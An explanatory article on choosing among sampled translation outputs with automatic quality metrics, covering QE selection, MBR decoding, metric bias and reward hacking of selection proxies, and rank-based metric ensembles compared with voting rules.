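# Combining several quality metrics by rank to choose among sampled outputs

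## Picking one output from many samples, and why a single metric misleads

Translation systems and large language models can write many different outputs for the same input. They generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step they assign a probability to every token that could come next. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token each time, so it gives a single output. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so a hundred runs on one German sentence may give a hundred English versions, some better than the greedy one and some worse. Having people choose among them is impractical for millions of sentences, so developers usually leave the choice to an automatic metric, a program that scores each output for quality.

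The practice is now common in machine translation. *Quit While You're Ahead* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the top systems in recent rounds of WMT, the field's yearly competition, chose among candidates this way, either while translating or while preparing training data. One reason is that a generator's own probabilities correlate poorly with translation quality. The result depends on whether the candidates include a good translation and whether the scorer picks it. Drawing more samples makes a good candidate more likely but does not improve the scorer.

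### Choosing by score

The simplest rule is best-of-N selection, which draws N outputs independently, scores each one, and returns the output with the highest score (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*). For chat assistants, the scorer is usually a reward model, a network trained on human preferences between responses. *When is more search useful?* (Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins, 2026) classes this kind of selection as test-time scaling, which means spending extra computation when the model is in use. The paper's experiments used 1,024 candidates for every source sentence.

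Translation has many quality metrics to choose from, and *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) uses seventeen. A lexical metric counts the words or characters that a candidate shares with another translation; chrF, for example, counts matching runs of characters. A neural metric is a trained network, such as COMET, which turns sentences into vectors and uses them to predict the score a human judge would give.

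Metrics also differ in what they need as input. A reference-based metric such as MetricX compares the candidate with a reference, usually a human translation. A quality-estimation (QE) metric such as CometKiwi uses only the source text and the candidate. Lexical metrics are reference-based because they count matches between the candidate and another translation. Neural metrics can be either type.

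In everyday use, there is no human reference to compare samples against. QE selection runs best-of-N with a QE metric, which needs no reference, as the scorer. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding keeps the reference-based metric but scores each sample against the other samples, which are called pseudo-references.

The name comes from decision theory, where "risk" means expected loss. Ideally one would pick the translation with the lowest expected loss against the true translation, weighting each possible translation by its chance of being the true one. Nobody knows those chances, and nobody can list every possible translation. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, go through the substitutions that make the rule usable. A set of samples replaces the list of all translations, the same samples serve as guesses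 at the true one, and a similarity score *u*, where higher is better, replaces the loss. For candidates y₁ to y_N the rule is then:

MBR score of yᵢ = (1/N) × [u(yᵢ, y₁) + u(yᵢ, y₂) + … + u(yᵢ, y_N)]

The candidate with the highest average score is selected. Because the metric compares every candidate with every pseudo-reference, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates. A pool of 128 candidates requires 16,384 comparisons, while QE selection requires 128 scorings.

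Three candidates are enough to work the rule by hand. In this example, the source is the German sentence "Der Zug fährt um neun ab", and the generator gives A, "The train leaves at nine"; B, "The train departs at nine"; and C, "The train leaves at noon". The metric is a crude lexical one, the share of a candidate's five words that also appear in the pseudo-reference.

| Candidate | against A | against B | against C | average |
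|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The train leaves at nine | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.87 |
| B: The train departs at nine | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| C: The train leaves at noon | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

A wins and is a good translation. But B, which is just as correct, ties with C, which would make a traveller miss the train, because a count of shared words drops by the same amount for a synonym as for a wrong time. Amrhein and Sennrich mention the same weakness in BLEU, a long-established lexical metric.

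If "The train departs at noon" replaces B, C has the highest average, again 0.87, and the system prints the wrong time. MBR decoding favours whatever the samples agree on, so an error that many samples share raises a candidate's score. MetricX compares a candidate with the pseudo-references without using the source sentence, so Kovacs and colleagues suspect that a fluent invention will score well if it appears in enough samples.

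### Why the winner's score is too high

One can think of a metric's score as the candidate's real quality plus a positive or negative error. Picking the highest score favours both good candidates and candidates with large positive errors. The winner therefore tends to be worse than its score suggests, even if the errors average zero over the whole pool.

Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions based on uncertain estimates of value. If three options are all worth zero and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate is 0.85 on average.

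Random errors in a metric may only inflate the score of the chosen sample. The choice can still be sensible, because a higher score still indicates, on average, a better candidate. Systematic errors are more serious. Amrhein and Sennrich give an example from German–English translation, in which a musician named Green leaves his band in 1970. MBR decoding with a lexical metric chose a translation with the right year, but with COMET it chose one with 1980. They found several similar errors in numbers and names, even though most of the samples in the pool had the correct ones. Apparently a wrong digit lowers the COMET score so little that slightly better wording elsewhere in the sentence can outweigh it.

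Selection also applies neural metrics to text unlike their training data. Amrhein and Sennrich point out that these metrics were trained on outputs of beam search, a decoding method that keeps several of the most probable partial outputs at each step. Samples are often of lower quality and contain errors that are rarer in beam search outputs. The metrics also weren't designed to compare a candidate with another machine output in place of a human reference. A larger pool raises the chance that a metric will score at least one candidate too highly, and that candidate may well be selected.

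### Metric bias, over-optimisation and reward hacking

Kovacs and colleagues use the term "metric bias" for the amount by which selection raises scores on the selecting metric, and on similar metrics, beyond the real gain in quality. If selection raises a metric's score by ten points but a careful reader would judge the improvement to be worth three, the bias is seven points.

Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, describe much the same problem, which they call metric overfitting. Their example is an English sentence about a committee postponing a meeting. MBR decoding with chrF produces a German translation with "postponieren", where the human reference has the ordinary verb "verschieben". The chrF score rises from 52.8 to 54.2, while COMET falls from 77.3 to 76.3.

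Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use "over-optimisation" to mean optimising so hard against a learned scorer that the true objective suffers. They connect it with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. As N grows, the winner's score keeps rising, but at some point its true quality stalls or begins to fall, and this is where over-optimisation starts. Metric bias can exist well before that point. In the example with ten points and three, quality did improve, but by less than the score.

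Reward hacking is an older and broader term from reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. Later work had to establish how imperfect the proxy is and how poor the performance becomes.

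*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as optimising a proxy that correlates with the true reward over the ordinary behaviour of some baseline system, and ending up with a lower true reward than the baseline achieved. The correlation requirement excludes measures that were never a reasonable stand-in for the goal, such as its exact opposite, even though optimising them would give terrible results.

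Khalaf and colleagues, writing about best-of-N and related methods, set an earlier threshold, saying that hacking occurs once true reward declines while the proxy still climbs. If a selector's pick from a thousand candidates is worse than its pick from fifty, yet still better than one unselected sample, Khalaf and colleagues would count it as hacking and Laidlaw and colleagues would not. So a test in which selection beats no selection clears a metric only under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because a smaller pool might have done better still. Work on translation uses the term more loosely than either. Kovacs and colleagues regard metric bias as an instance of reward hacking because the score improves without quality necessarily improving.

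### Who can judge the chosen outputs

If the metric that chose the outputs also evaluates them, the result means little. QE selection always picks the output with the highest QE score in its pool, whatever its quality. MBR decoding is slightly less circular because the evaluation can use a human reference where the selection used pseudo-references, but the same network computes both scores and is prone to the same errors. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues select and evaluate with the same version of COMET in part of their study. They describe the improvement there as gain in the selection objective and warn that it may not carry over to other metrics.

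The usual precaution is to evaluate with a different metric. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term "metric interference" for any case where the same metric, or a related one, has both shaped the outputs and scored them. They argue that changing the metric helps only if the two metrics share no errors, so that their scores agree only because of real quality. That is doubtful for neural metrics, most of which have similar training data and architectures. If COMET gives a nearly perfect score to an output with the wrong year, a network trained on similar human ratings may do so too. According to Kovacs and colleagues, earlier work relied on changing the metric without testing whether this precaution worked.

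This leaves human judgement, and the accepted form of it in translation research is MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics). *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) sets out a version in which professional translators read each segment, usually a sentence, in the context of its document and mark up to five errors. They give each error a severity and a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style. A major error adds 5 points and a minor one adds 1, except that minor punctuation errors add 0.1. A segment too garbled to analyse gets 25 points. Neutral remarks, which record a reader's taste, add nothing. The total is a penalty from 0 for a perfect segment to 25 for the worst, and if several annotators mark the same segment, their scores are averaged. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave a stable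 ranking of translation systems and still distinguished between them.

On this scale, the train that leaves "at noon" would presumably incur 5 points for a major accuracy error, and "departs" for "leaves" would incur none, although the two scored the same on the word count. MQM annotators are still far from unanimous. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites pairwise agreement of about 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English, which is better than for methods that ask for one overall rating. MQM annotation is also too slow and expensive to use for choosing among 128 candidates for every sentence a system translates.

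Kovacs and colleagues propose ranking the same candidates with several metrics and choosing the one with the best combined rank. A candidate that ranks high because one metric doesn't detect its flaws should rank lower under metrics that do.

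## The four rank rules, with a worked example

The metrics that rank the candidates are together known as an ensemble. In outline, the method works like this:

```
for each metric:
    score every candidate
    sort the candidates from best to worst
    record each candidate's position as its rank, starting from 0
for each candidate:
    reduce its ranks to one number
return the candidate with the lowest number
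```

The first loop uses the scores from QE metrics directly and MBR scores for reference-based metrics. It sorts the candidates from best to worst on each metric, starting at rank 0. The highest score ranks first on COMET, but the lowest ranks first on MetricX, which predicts a penalty, and on TER, a lexical metric that counts the edits needed to turn the candidate into the reference. In a pool of 128, the worst candidate has rank 127.

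Kovacs and colleagues tried four ways of reducing the ranks to one number. If a candidate has ranks r₁ to r_k under k metrics, the formulas are:

rankAvg = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k) / k

rankMed = median of r₁, r₂, …, r_k

rankMax = largest of r₁, r₂, …, r_k

rank75q = 75th percentile of r₁, r₂, …, r_k

The paper's text calls the last of these the "0.75th quartile", but its pseudocode takes the 0.75 quantile, which is the 75th percentile. The code uses NumPy, a Python library that by default sorts the k ranks, goes three quarters of the way along the list, and interpolates if that point falls between two ranks. With five metrics, that point is exactly the second-worst rank.

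### Six candidates and five metrics

Suppose that a pool holds six candidates, A to F, and that five metrics rank them like this:

| Candidate | Ranks under metrics 1 to 5 | Average | Median | Worst | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 5, 5 | 2.0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 | 1.6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 3, 4, 5, 0, 0 | 2.4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
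| E | 4, 5, 3, 3, 1 | 3.2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| F | 5, 3, 4, 4, 3 | 3.8 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

rankAvg picks C, rankMed picks A, rankMax picks B, and rank75q picks C. The example exaggerates the differences, since the four rules usually score much more alike on real translations.

A wins on the median because three of the five metrics rank it first. Its median would be 0 whatever the other two ranks were. Whether that is desirable depends on why two metrics rank A last, which the ranks alone don't show. They may be lexical metrics that penalise a good synonym, in which case rankMed is right to disregard them. But they may also be the only two metrics in the ensemble that are sensitive to a wrong year, and then rankMed selects an output with the wrong year.

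No metric ranks B first, but none ranks it below third. rankMax uses only a candidate's worst rank, so C's single 4 makes it lose to B. This gives each metric something close to a veto, though a candidate with a bad rank can still win if every rival has a worse one. Suppose that thirteen metrics order 128 candidates identically and a fourteenth, bad metric exactly reverses the order. The candidate that the thirteen metrics rank first has a worst rank of 127, so rankMax instead chooses one from the middle of the list, with a worst rank of 64. The other three rules still choose the thirteen metrics' top candidate.

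C wins under both rankAvg and rank75q, but for different reasons. rankAvg averages all five ranks, and C's one poor rank raises its average less than A's two do. With five metrics, rank75q is the second-worst rank, so it stays low if only one metric ranks the output poorly. The two scores diverge more when that poor rank is more extreme. In a pool of 128, if metric 5 ranked C 100th instead of 4th, C's average would rise from 1.6 to 20.8, while its 75th percentile would still be 1.

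Some of the rules are equivalent when the ensemble has only one or two metrics. With one metric, all four choose the output that ranks best on that metric, which is ordinary QE selection or MBR decoding. With two, the median is the midpoint of the two ranks, so rankMed and rankAvg are the same rule. Kovacs and colleagues report identical results for these two rules when the ensemble is MetricX plus its QE version. With two metrics, rank75q is a weighted average that puts a quarter of the weight on the better rank and three quarters on the worse.

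### Ranks against scores

A more obvious method, averaging the metrics' raw scores, works poorly because the metrics use different scales. Greedy translations in Kovacs and colleagues' test data average 1.58 on MetricX and 82.3 on XCOMET-XXL, a large metric from the COMET family. Selecting with MetricX improves its average by 0.9, and selecting with XCOMET-XXL improves its average by 7.6. If the two scores were added, with the sign of MetricX flipped, nearly every choice would depend on XCOMET-XXL alone.

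Standardising puts the metrics on a common scale by subtracting each metric's average over the pool and dividing by its standard deviation, so a score of 2 on any metric means two standard deviations above the pool's average. But outliers can still have a large effect. In a pool of 128, a candidate can stand as much as 11.3 standard deviations above the average if a metric scores it highly and gives all the others the same lower score. That case is extreme, but selection tends to pick candidates with unusually large errors. Ranks are evenly spaced, so the best candidate is never more than about 1.7 standard deviations above the average rank. One of k metrics can change a candidate's average rank by at most 127/k places, which is about 25 with five metrics and nine with fourteen.

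In *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web*, Dwork, Kumar and colleagues (2001) favoured ranks for a similar reason. They were combining results from several search engines, and they argued that the order a scoring function produces makes more sense than the scores, which are often meaningless or inaccurate.

The drawback is that ranks show the order of the candidates but not how far apart their scores are. In one example from Kovacs and colleagues' study, an online seller who has been asked whether an order has shipped answers, in Chinese, that it hasn't yet and can ship in the afternoon. The paper gives eight English translations. XCOMET-XXL scores them almost the same, between 0.997 and 1.000, while CometKiwi23-XXL's scores range from 0.70 to 0.87. The 0.70 is for a translation that wrongly says the item is out of stock, which the human annotator gave 10 penalty points for accuracy. XCOMET-XXL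 ranks that translation first.

Averaging the two scores would place the false translation last of the eight, but averaging the two ranks places it sixth, ahead of a translation in which the annotator marked no errors. Ranking gives XCOMET-XXL's range of 0.003 the same weight as CometKiwi's range of 0.17, so a difference that is probably noise cancels out one that isn't. More metrics would dilute the effect, and most pairs of metrics don't share a scale as these two do. Still, the problem is likely to be common when the generator is good, because many of its candidates will be nearly equal in quality and ranking orders them anyway.

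Voting theory calls this kind of loss distortion. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that treats training on human preferences as an election. It defines the distortion of a choice as the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average benefit to the average benefit of what was chosen, given that the chooser saw only comparisons. The ratio can be very large when metrics take the place of voters. Suppose that three metrics score X at 0.01 and Y at 0, while two metrics score X at 0 and Y at 1. X has the better average rank, but its average score is 0.006 against 0.4 for Y, a factor of 67.

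Ignoring the size of the gaps is a loss only if large gaps reflect real differences in quality. If the two metrics gave Y a score of 1 because of a flaw they share, ignoring the gap is the right choice. The case for ranks is therefore strongest when metrics make occasional large errors, and weakest when a large gap usually reflects a real mistake in an output, as CometKiwi's did with the seller.

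### Ties, near-copies and added candidates

Ties can arise at two points. A metric may give several candidates the same score, in which case they can all take the best of the tied positions, all take the average, or keep the order the sort leaves them in. Kovacs and colleagues' pseudocode omits the function that assigns ranks, so it doesn't show which convention they used. It does look up ranks by the text of the translation, so identical samples always get the same rank.

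Candidates can also tie on the final number. The pseudocode then returns the tied candidate that comes first in the list of samples. Such ties are less likely under rankAvg because, with five metrics and 128 candidates, it can take 636 different values, while the other three rules can take only 128. Someone who prefers the median could break its ties by the average rank, using the ranks already computed.

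Near-copies are a more serious problem because a candidate's rank depends on what else is in the pool. Suppose the six candidates are joined by three close paraphrases of B, which every metric ranks directly behind B. B's average rank stays at 2.0. C keeps its rank on the four metrics that place it above B, but metric 5 places it below B, so its rank there drops from 4 to 7. C's average rank rises from 1.6 to 2.2, and rankAvg now picks B instead of C, even though neither output has changed.

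rankMax is open to the same effect. Three near-copies of C, each directly behind it, push B from rank 2 to rank 5 under four of the metrics. C's worst rank is still 4, so rankMax switches from B to C. In both cases rankMed stays with A and rank75q with C, although one can construct pools in which added candidates change their choices too.

Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model's samples tend to cluster around a few answers, with variants that differ only in wording, and that the number of variants in the pool depends partly on how the sampling was done. Exact duplicates are easy to merge, but paraphrases are harder. One remedy in their survey, designed for training reward models, gives a response less weight the more close neighbours it has. A rank could use similar weights by adding up the weights of the candidates above a given one instead of counting them. This would require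 deciding how close two translations must be to count as neighbours.

Near-copies may deserve some influence on the choice, though. MBR decoding treats agreement among samples as evidence, so it already favours a translation with many paraphrases in the pool. Ranking also pushes down any candidate that a metric placed below the cluster of near-copies. An average of raw QE scores avoids this second effect because each score depends only on the source and the candidate, so a new candidate can change the winner only by winning itself. Standardised scores don't have this property, because every new candidate changes the pool's average and standard deviation.

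### The same rules in elections

The four rules are closely related to voting methods, some of which are centuries old. Each metric corresponds to a voter, and its ranking of the outputs corresponds to a ballot.

rankAvg is the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. A candidate gets one point from each voter for every rival that the voter ranks lower, and the highest total wins. With six candidates, a rank of r is worth 5 − r points. In the example C has 17 points, A and B have 15 each, D has 13, E has 9 and F has 6. Because a lower rank always means more points, the highest Borda total and the lowest average rank pick the same winner. Dwork and colleagues describe Borda's method in just this way, as sorting candidates by the sum of their positions, and mention the median position as an alternative.

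According to Halpern and colleagues, Borda rewards broad acceptability over depth of support, and the classic complaint is that it favours bland options over distinctive ones. They also explain that, under idealised conditions, a reward model trained in the usual way on comparisons by people who disagree ranks responses by their Borda scores. So a single reward model may already be a kind of rankAvg over its annotators, even before it is combined with others.

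Another well-known weakness of Borda is that it can fail to pick a Condorcet winner, a candidate that beats every rival in head-to-head majority votes. The Marquis de Condorcet argued in 1785 that such a candidate should come first. In the worked example, A is the Condorcet winner because metrics 1, 2 and 3 rank it above everything else, yet rankAvg picks C. Dwork and colleagues give a repair that takes little computation. They start from the Borda order and move a candidate up past its neighbour whenever a majority of the rankings puts it higher. In the example, this moves A to the top.

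rankMed nearly coincides with Bucklin voting, named after James W. Bucklin of Grand Junction, Colorado. The count begins with first choices. If no candidate has a majority, second choices are added, then third choices, until someone does. An encyclopedia entry hosted by the Swiss university EPFL describes the winner as one of the candidates with the best median ranking. That holds with an odd number of metrics, where the only difference from rankMed is in ties, which Bucklin's rule settles by counting who has more votes at that stage. With an even number the two can disagree. Ranks of 0, 0, 3 and 3 have a median of 1.5, which beats a median of 2 from four ranks of 2. Bucklin's rule needs three of the four voters, so it reaches the steady candidate one round earlier.

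rankMax corresponds to fallback bargaining, a procedure that Brams and Kilgour (2001), in *Fallback bargaining*, set out for negotiators. Each side ranks the options. All of them begin by insisting on their first choice, then concede their second, and continue in lockstep until one option is acceptable to everyone. Merlin and Congar, in *A Characterization of the Maxmin Rule in the Context of Voting*, state that this is equivalent to ordering the options by the lowest place that any voter gives them. In the example, B is the first candidate on all five lists, and it gets there in the third round.

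Brams and Kilgour add that the outcome may differ if the procedure requires something other than unanimity. If three of the five metrics are enough, A wins in the first round, as under rankMed. If four are needed, C wins in the second round, as under rank75q. If all five are needed, B wins in the third. With five metrics, choosing among these three rules therefore means choosing how many metrics must accept a candidate. For other numbers of metrics, interpolation makes this correspondence slightly inexact. The fourth rule, rankAvg, sets no threshold and lets a good rank under one metric make up for a bad one under another.

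Dwork and colleagues show that if the candidates' median positions are all different and form a complete ranking, that ranking minimizes the total number of places the candidates move from their positions in the original lists. The worked example doesn't meet this condition, because D and E both have a median of 3. In a patent application, *Efficient similarity search and classification via rank aggregation*, Fagin, Ravikumar and Sivakumar (2004) treat the search for a database item similar to a query as an election, and return the candidate with the best median rank. Their conference paper of the same title was later corrected by Andoni, Fagin and colleagues (2008) in *Corrigendum to Efficient Similarity Search and Classification via Rank Aggregation*.

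The analogy with elections is limited because metrics are estimates of the same thing, whereas voters are entitled to their own preferences. A bargaining procedure that protects each voter has a claim to fairness, but there is no reason to protect a metric that is wrong. The search-engine work is a closer match because its main concern was spam, meaning pages whose authors had tricked an engine into ranking them too high. Dwork and colleagues assume that the majority of engines usually orders two pages as human evaluators would. If fewer than half of the engines rank a spam page too high, it then loses to good pages under any rule that respects majorities. If most of them do, no way of combining their rankings will correct the error. Likewise, combining ranks won't correct for a flaw in a translation that three of five metrics miss, and metrics that resemble one another are likely to miss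 the same flaws.

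## Which metrics are put together

All four rules weight every metric in the ensemble equally, however accurate it is and however closely it resembles the others, so choosing the metrics also determines how much weight each metric design gets. If an ensemble has four versions of one metric and one version of another, the first design is counted four times and the second once.

Kovacs and colleagues tested nine groups of metrics under each of the four rules, along with nine two-step procedures that need less computation. They generated translations with Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model from 2023, giving it five example translations in each prompt. For each source sentence, they drew 128 candidates by epsilon sampling, which excludes any next token whose probability is below a small threshold and samples from the rest.

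The study covers 14 language pairs. Ten go from English into Swahili, Igbo, Somali, Hausa, Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam, Gujarati, Hungarian and Vietnamese, with sentences from FLORES-200, a multilingual test collection. The other four are English–German and English–Chinese in both directions, with text from WMT. The researchers used development data (WMT 2022 and the FLORES-200 development set) to choose among ensembles and reported results on separate test data (WMT 2023 and the FLORES-200 test set).

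Nine groups of metrics combined under four rules, plus nine two-step procedures at five settings each, make 81 variants. Picking the best of 81 by automatic scores carries the same risk of a winner's curse as picking the best of 128 translations, because the top score can overstate the winner's quality. Testing on separate data removes the part of this error that comes from which sentences happened to be in the development set, but not the part that comes from a bias the metrics show on both sets. The appendix table labelled as development results repeats the test figures, so readers can't see how the variants compared when the researchers chose among them.

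MetricX-QE, the QE version of MetricX, also had a small influence on the candidates, because the five examples in each prompt were drawn at random from reference translations it had scored as perfect. This shouldn't favour one selection method much over another, since they all used the same pool of candidates. A more serious limit is that the study used one generator, one style of prompt and one pool size.

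### The metric families

MetricX is a multilingual language model that Google trained to predict human ratings of translations. The reference-based version takes the candidate and the reference as input, but not the source, while MetricX-QE takes the source and the candidate. The study used the 2023 version. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes a later version, MetricX-25.

The study uses six general-purpose metrics from the COMET family. Their developers, mainly at the translation company Unbabel and its academic partners, also trained them on human ratings, many from WMT. COMET22 takes the source, the candidate and the reference as input. XCOMET-XL and XCOMET-XXL take the same three texts and also mark where the errors are. CometKiwi22, CometKiwi23-XL and CometKiwi23-XXL are QE metrics. XL and XXL refer to network size, and the two XXL metrics needed a GPU with 80 GB of memory.

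Three more metrics adapt COMET to particular languages. The study uses AfriCOMET and AfriCOMET-QE only for translations into the four African languages, and IndicCOMET only for translations into the four Indian ones. For the other six language pairs, 14 of the study's 17 metrics remain.

BLEURT, another network trained on human ratings, compares the candidate with a reference. YiSi matches words in the two texts by how close their vectors are, so a synonym can count as a match. It uses a pretrained language model but needs no training on ratings. The four lexical metrics are chrF, chrF++, sentBLEU and TER. Of these, chrF compares runs of characters, chrF++ also compares single words and word pairs, and sentBLEU is BLEU computed on one sentence.

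The study's scores roughly show how alike these metrics are. Selecting with MetricX improves the average MetricX score by 0.92 over greedy decoding. Selecting with MetricX-QE achieves 74% of that improvement, compared with 36% for XCOMET-XXL, 25% for BLEURT and 4% for chrF. chrF++ is almost identical to chrF, and selecting with either one gives the same average chrF score, 58.6.

A metric's family is an imperfect guide to which other metrics it resembles, though. As measured by XCOMET-XXL, selecting with CometKiwi23-XXL achieves 57% of the improvement from selecting with XCOMET-XXL itself, compared with 54% for XCOMET-XL, 42% for MetricX and 32% for COMET22. By this measure, XCOMET-XXL is closer to MetricX, a Google metric, than to COMET22, an older member of its own family. Lexical metrics can also differ from each other. Selecting with TER gives a chrF of 55.7, below the 57.2 of greedy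 decoding, although an unselected sample might score even lower. All these percentages reflect shared accuracy as well as shared errors.

### The nine groups

The table gives the members for language pairs without a regional metric. The names are the study's own.

| Group | Members | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| all | both MetricX versions, COMET22, both XCOMETs, all three CometKiwis, BLEURT, YiSi and the four lexical metrics | every available metric |
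| noLex | all, without chrF, chrF++, sentBLEU and TER | no lexical metrics |
| qe | MetricX-QE, CometKiwi23-XXL, CometKiwi23-XL, CometKiwi22 | no reference needed |
| top | MetricX, MetricX-QE, XCOMET-XXL, XCOMET-XL, CometKiwi23-XXL, CometKiwi23-XL | best results in WMT's 2023 comparison of metrics |
| topQe | MetricX-QE, CometKiwi23-XXL, CometKiwi23-XL | best QE metrics |
| mxmxqe | MetricX, MetricX-QE | one design with and without a reference |
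| noNC | MetricX, MetricX-QE, CometKiwi22, COMET22, BLEURT, YiSi, chrF, chrF++, sentBLEU, TER | licence permits commercial use |
| noNCnoLex | MetricX, MetricX-QE, COMET22, BLEURT, YiSi | commercial use, no lexical metrics |
| noNCQe | MetricX-QE | commercial use, QE only |

The ensembles *all*, *noLex*, *noNC* and *noNCnoLex* include a regional metric where one exists. AfriCOMET-QE is also in *qe* and *noNCQe*. An average over the 14 language pairs therefore combines results from somewhat different ensembles. For ten of the pairs, *noNCQe* contains only one metric, so it is equivalent to selecting with a single QE metric.

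Counting votes by family shows how differently the groups weight the same metrics:

| Group | MetricX | COMET | BLEURT | YiSi | Lexical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| noLex | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| qe | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| top | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| topQe | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| mxmxqe | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| noNC | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
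| noNCnoLex | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| noNCQe | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The group called top contains six metrics from only two families, and four are COMET metrics. If all four rank the same candidate first, rankMed selects it regardless of the other two.

rankMax behaves differently. An exact copy of a metric never changes a candidate's worst rank, so adding one has no effect under rankMax, whereas under rankAvg the copied metric counts twice. The near-copies chrF and chrF++ thus have almost two full votes under rankAvg and little more than one veto between them under rankMax.

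Averaging the ranks within each family before averaging across families would remove the imbalance. Suppose that in top, both MetricX versions rank candidate P 40th and the four COMET metrics rank it 10th, while candidate Q is 20th under MetricX and 22nd under COMET. P has the better plain average, 20 against 21.3, but if each family counts once, Q has the better average, 21 against 25. None of the nine groups works this way, and the choice of families would be partly a matter of taste because the boundaries between them are doubtful.

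### A licensing rule that changes the balance

The noNC set excludes metrics for legal reasons, not quality. It leaves out both XCOMET metrics and both CometKiwi23 metrics, four of the six metrics at the top of WMT's comparison. This also lowers COMET's share of the votes from 43% in the full set to 20% and raises the lexical share from 29% to 40%. Human annotators later rated rankAvg with noNC best overall, but noNC both removes four large networks and spreads the votes more evenly across families, so the effects of these two changes can't be separated.

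The noNC group also has only three metrics that use the source sentence: MetricX-QE, CometKiwi22 and COMET22. The other seven use only the samples, so they can't detect an invention that many samples share.

It is unclear whether CometKiwi22 belongs in noNC. The appendix lists it there, but not in noNCnoLex or noNCQe, where it would also belong if its licence allowed commercial use. The paper's table of members leaves it out of both two-step procedures built from commercially usable metrics. In describing the human evaluation, Kovacs and colleagues count CometKiwi among the metrics with restrictions, using the name for the whole family.

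The scores also suggest that noNC does not include CometKiwi22. Selecting with rankAvg and noNC raises the average CometKiwi22 score by 1.0 point over greedy decoding, while selecting with noNCnoLex, which excludes CometKiwi22, raises it by 1.1. The four lexical metrics in noNC would reduce the gain, but including CometKiwi22 should have increased it. The appendix probably contains an error. If so, four of the nine metrics in noNC (44%) are lexical, and only two use the source.

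It is unclear whether lexical metrics should get so many votes. On Chinese–English, Kovacs and colleagues found a rank correlation with human MQM scores of 0.34 for XCOMET-XL and 0.09 for chrF, when both compared candidates with pseudo-references. On English–Malayalam the gap was much smaller, 0.17 against 0.15. These figures come from translations that had already gone through selection or greedy decoding, so they may not hold for a full pool. Kovacs and colleagues also cite earlier work in which combining metrics improved the detection of critical errors. Lexical metrics might help detect wrong numbers and names, to which COMET is fairly insensitive.

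### Filtering first to save computation

A two-step ensemble first uses QE metrics to reduce the 128 candidates to the best N, where N is 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. It then uses MBR decoding with reference-based metrics to choose one of these. For example, allQE(32)allMBR uses all QE metrics to keep 32 candidates and all reference-based metrics to choose one of them.

Three of the nine procedures split a single-step group in this way, using the "all", "top" or commercially usable set of metrics. Two more use the "all" and commercially usable sets but drop the lexical metrics from the MBR step. The last four use one metric in each step, with MetricX-QE or CometKiwi23-XXL as the filter and MetricX or XCOMET-XXL for MBR decoding.

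The saving comes from the difference in cost between the two kinds of metric, 128 calls to a QE metric against 16,384 to a reference-based one. If the filter keeps 32 candidates and they also serve as the only pseudo-references, the second step takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 calls per metric. For language pairs without regional metrics, the totals are:

| Procedure | QE calls | Reference-based calls | Total |
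|---|---|---|---|
| QE selection, one metric | 128 | 0 | 128 |
| MBR decoding, one metric | 0 | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| rankAvg with qe | 512 | 0 | 512 |
| rankAvg with top | 384 | 49,152 | 49,536 |
| rankAvg with all | 512 | 163,840 | 164,352 |
| mxQE(32)mxMBR | 128 | 1,024 | 1,152 |
| allQE(32)allMBR | 512 | 10,240 | 10,752 |

The number of calls is only a rough measure of computation, because a call to XCOMET-XXL takes far more computation than counting matching characters. COMET22 can also save computation by calculating each sentence's vector once and reusing it in every comparison.

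Kovacs and colleagues don't say explicitly that the filter also cuts the pseudo-references, but they describe the second step as MBR decoding "on the N resulting candidates", which suggests that it does. Their claim that two-step ensembles take less computation than standard MBR decoding with a single metric also suggests this. With all 128 pseudo-references, allQE(32)allMBR would need 41,472 calls, more than the 16,384 of single-metric MBR decoding. With 32 it would need 10,752, which is consistent with the claim. At N = 64, the claim fails for this ensemble even if the pseudo-references are also cut to 64.

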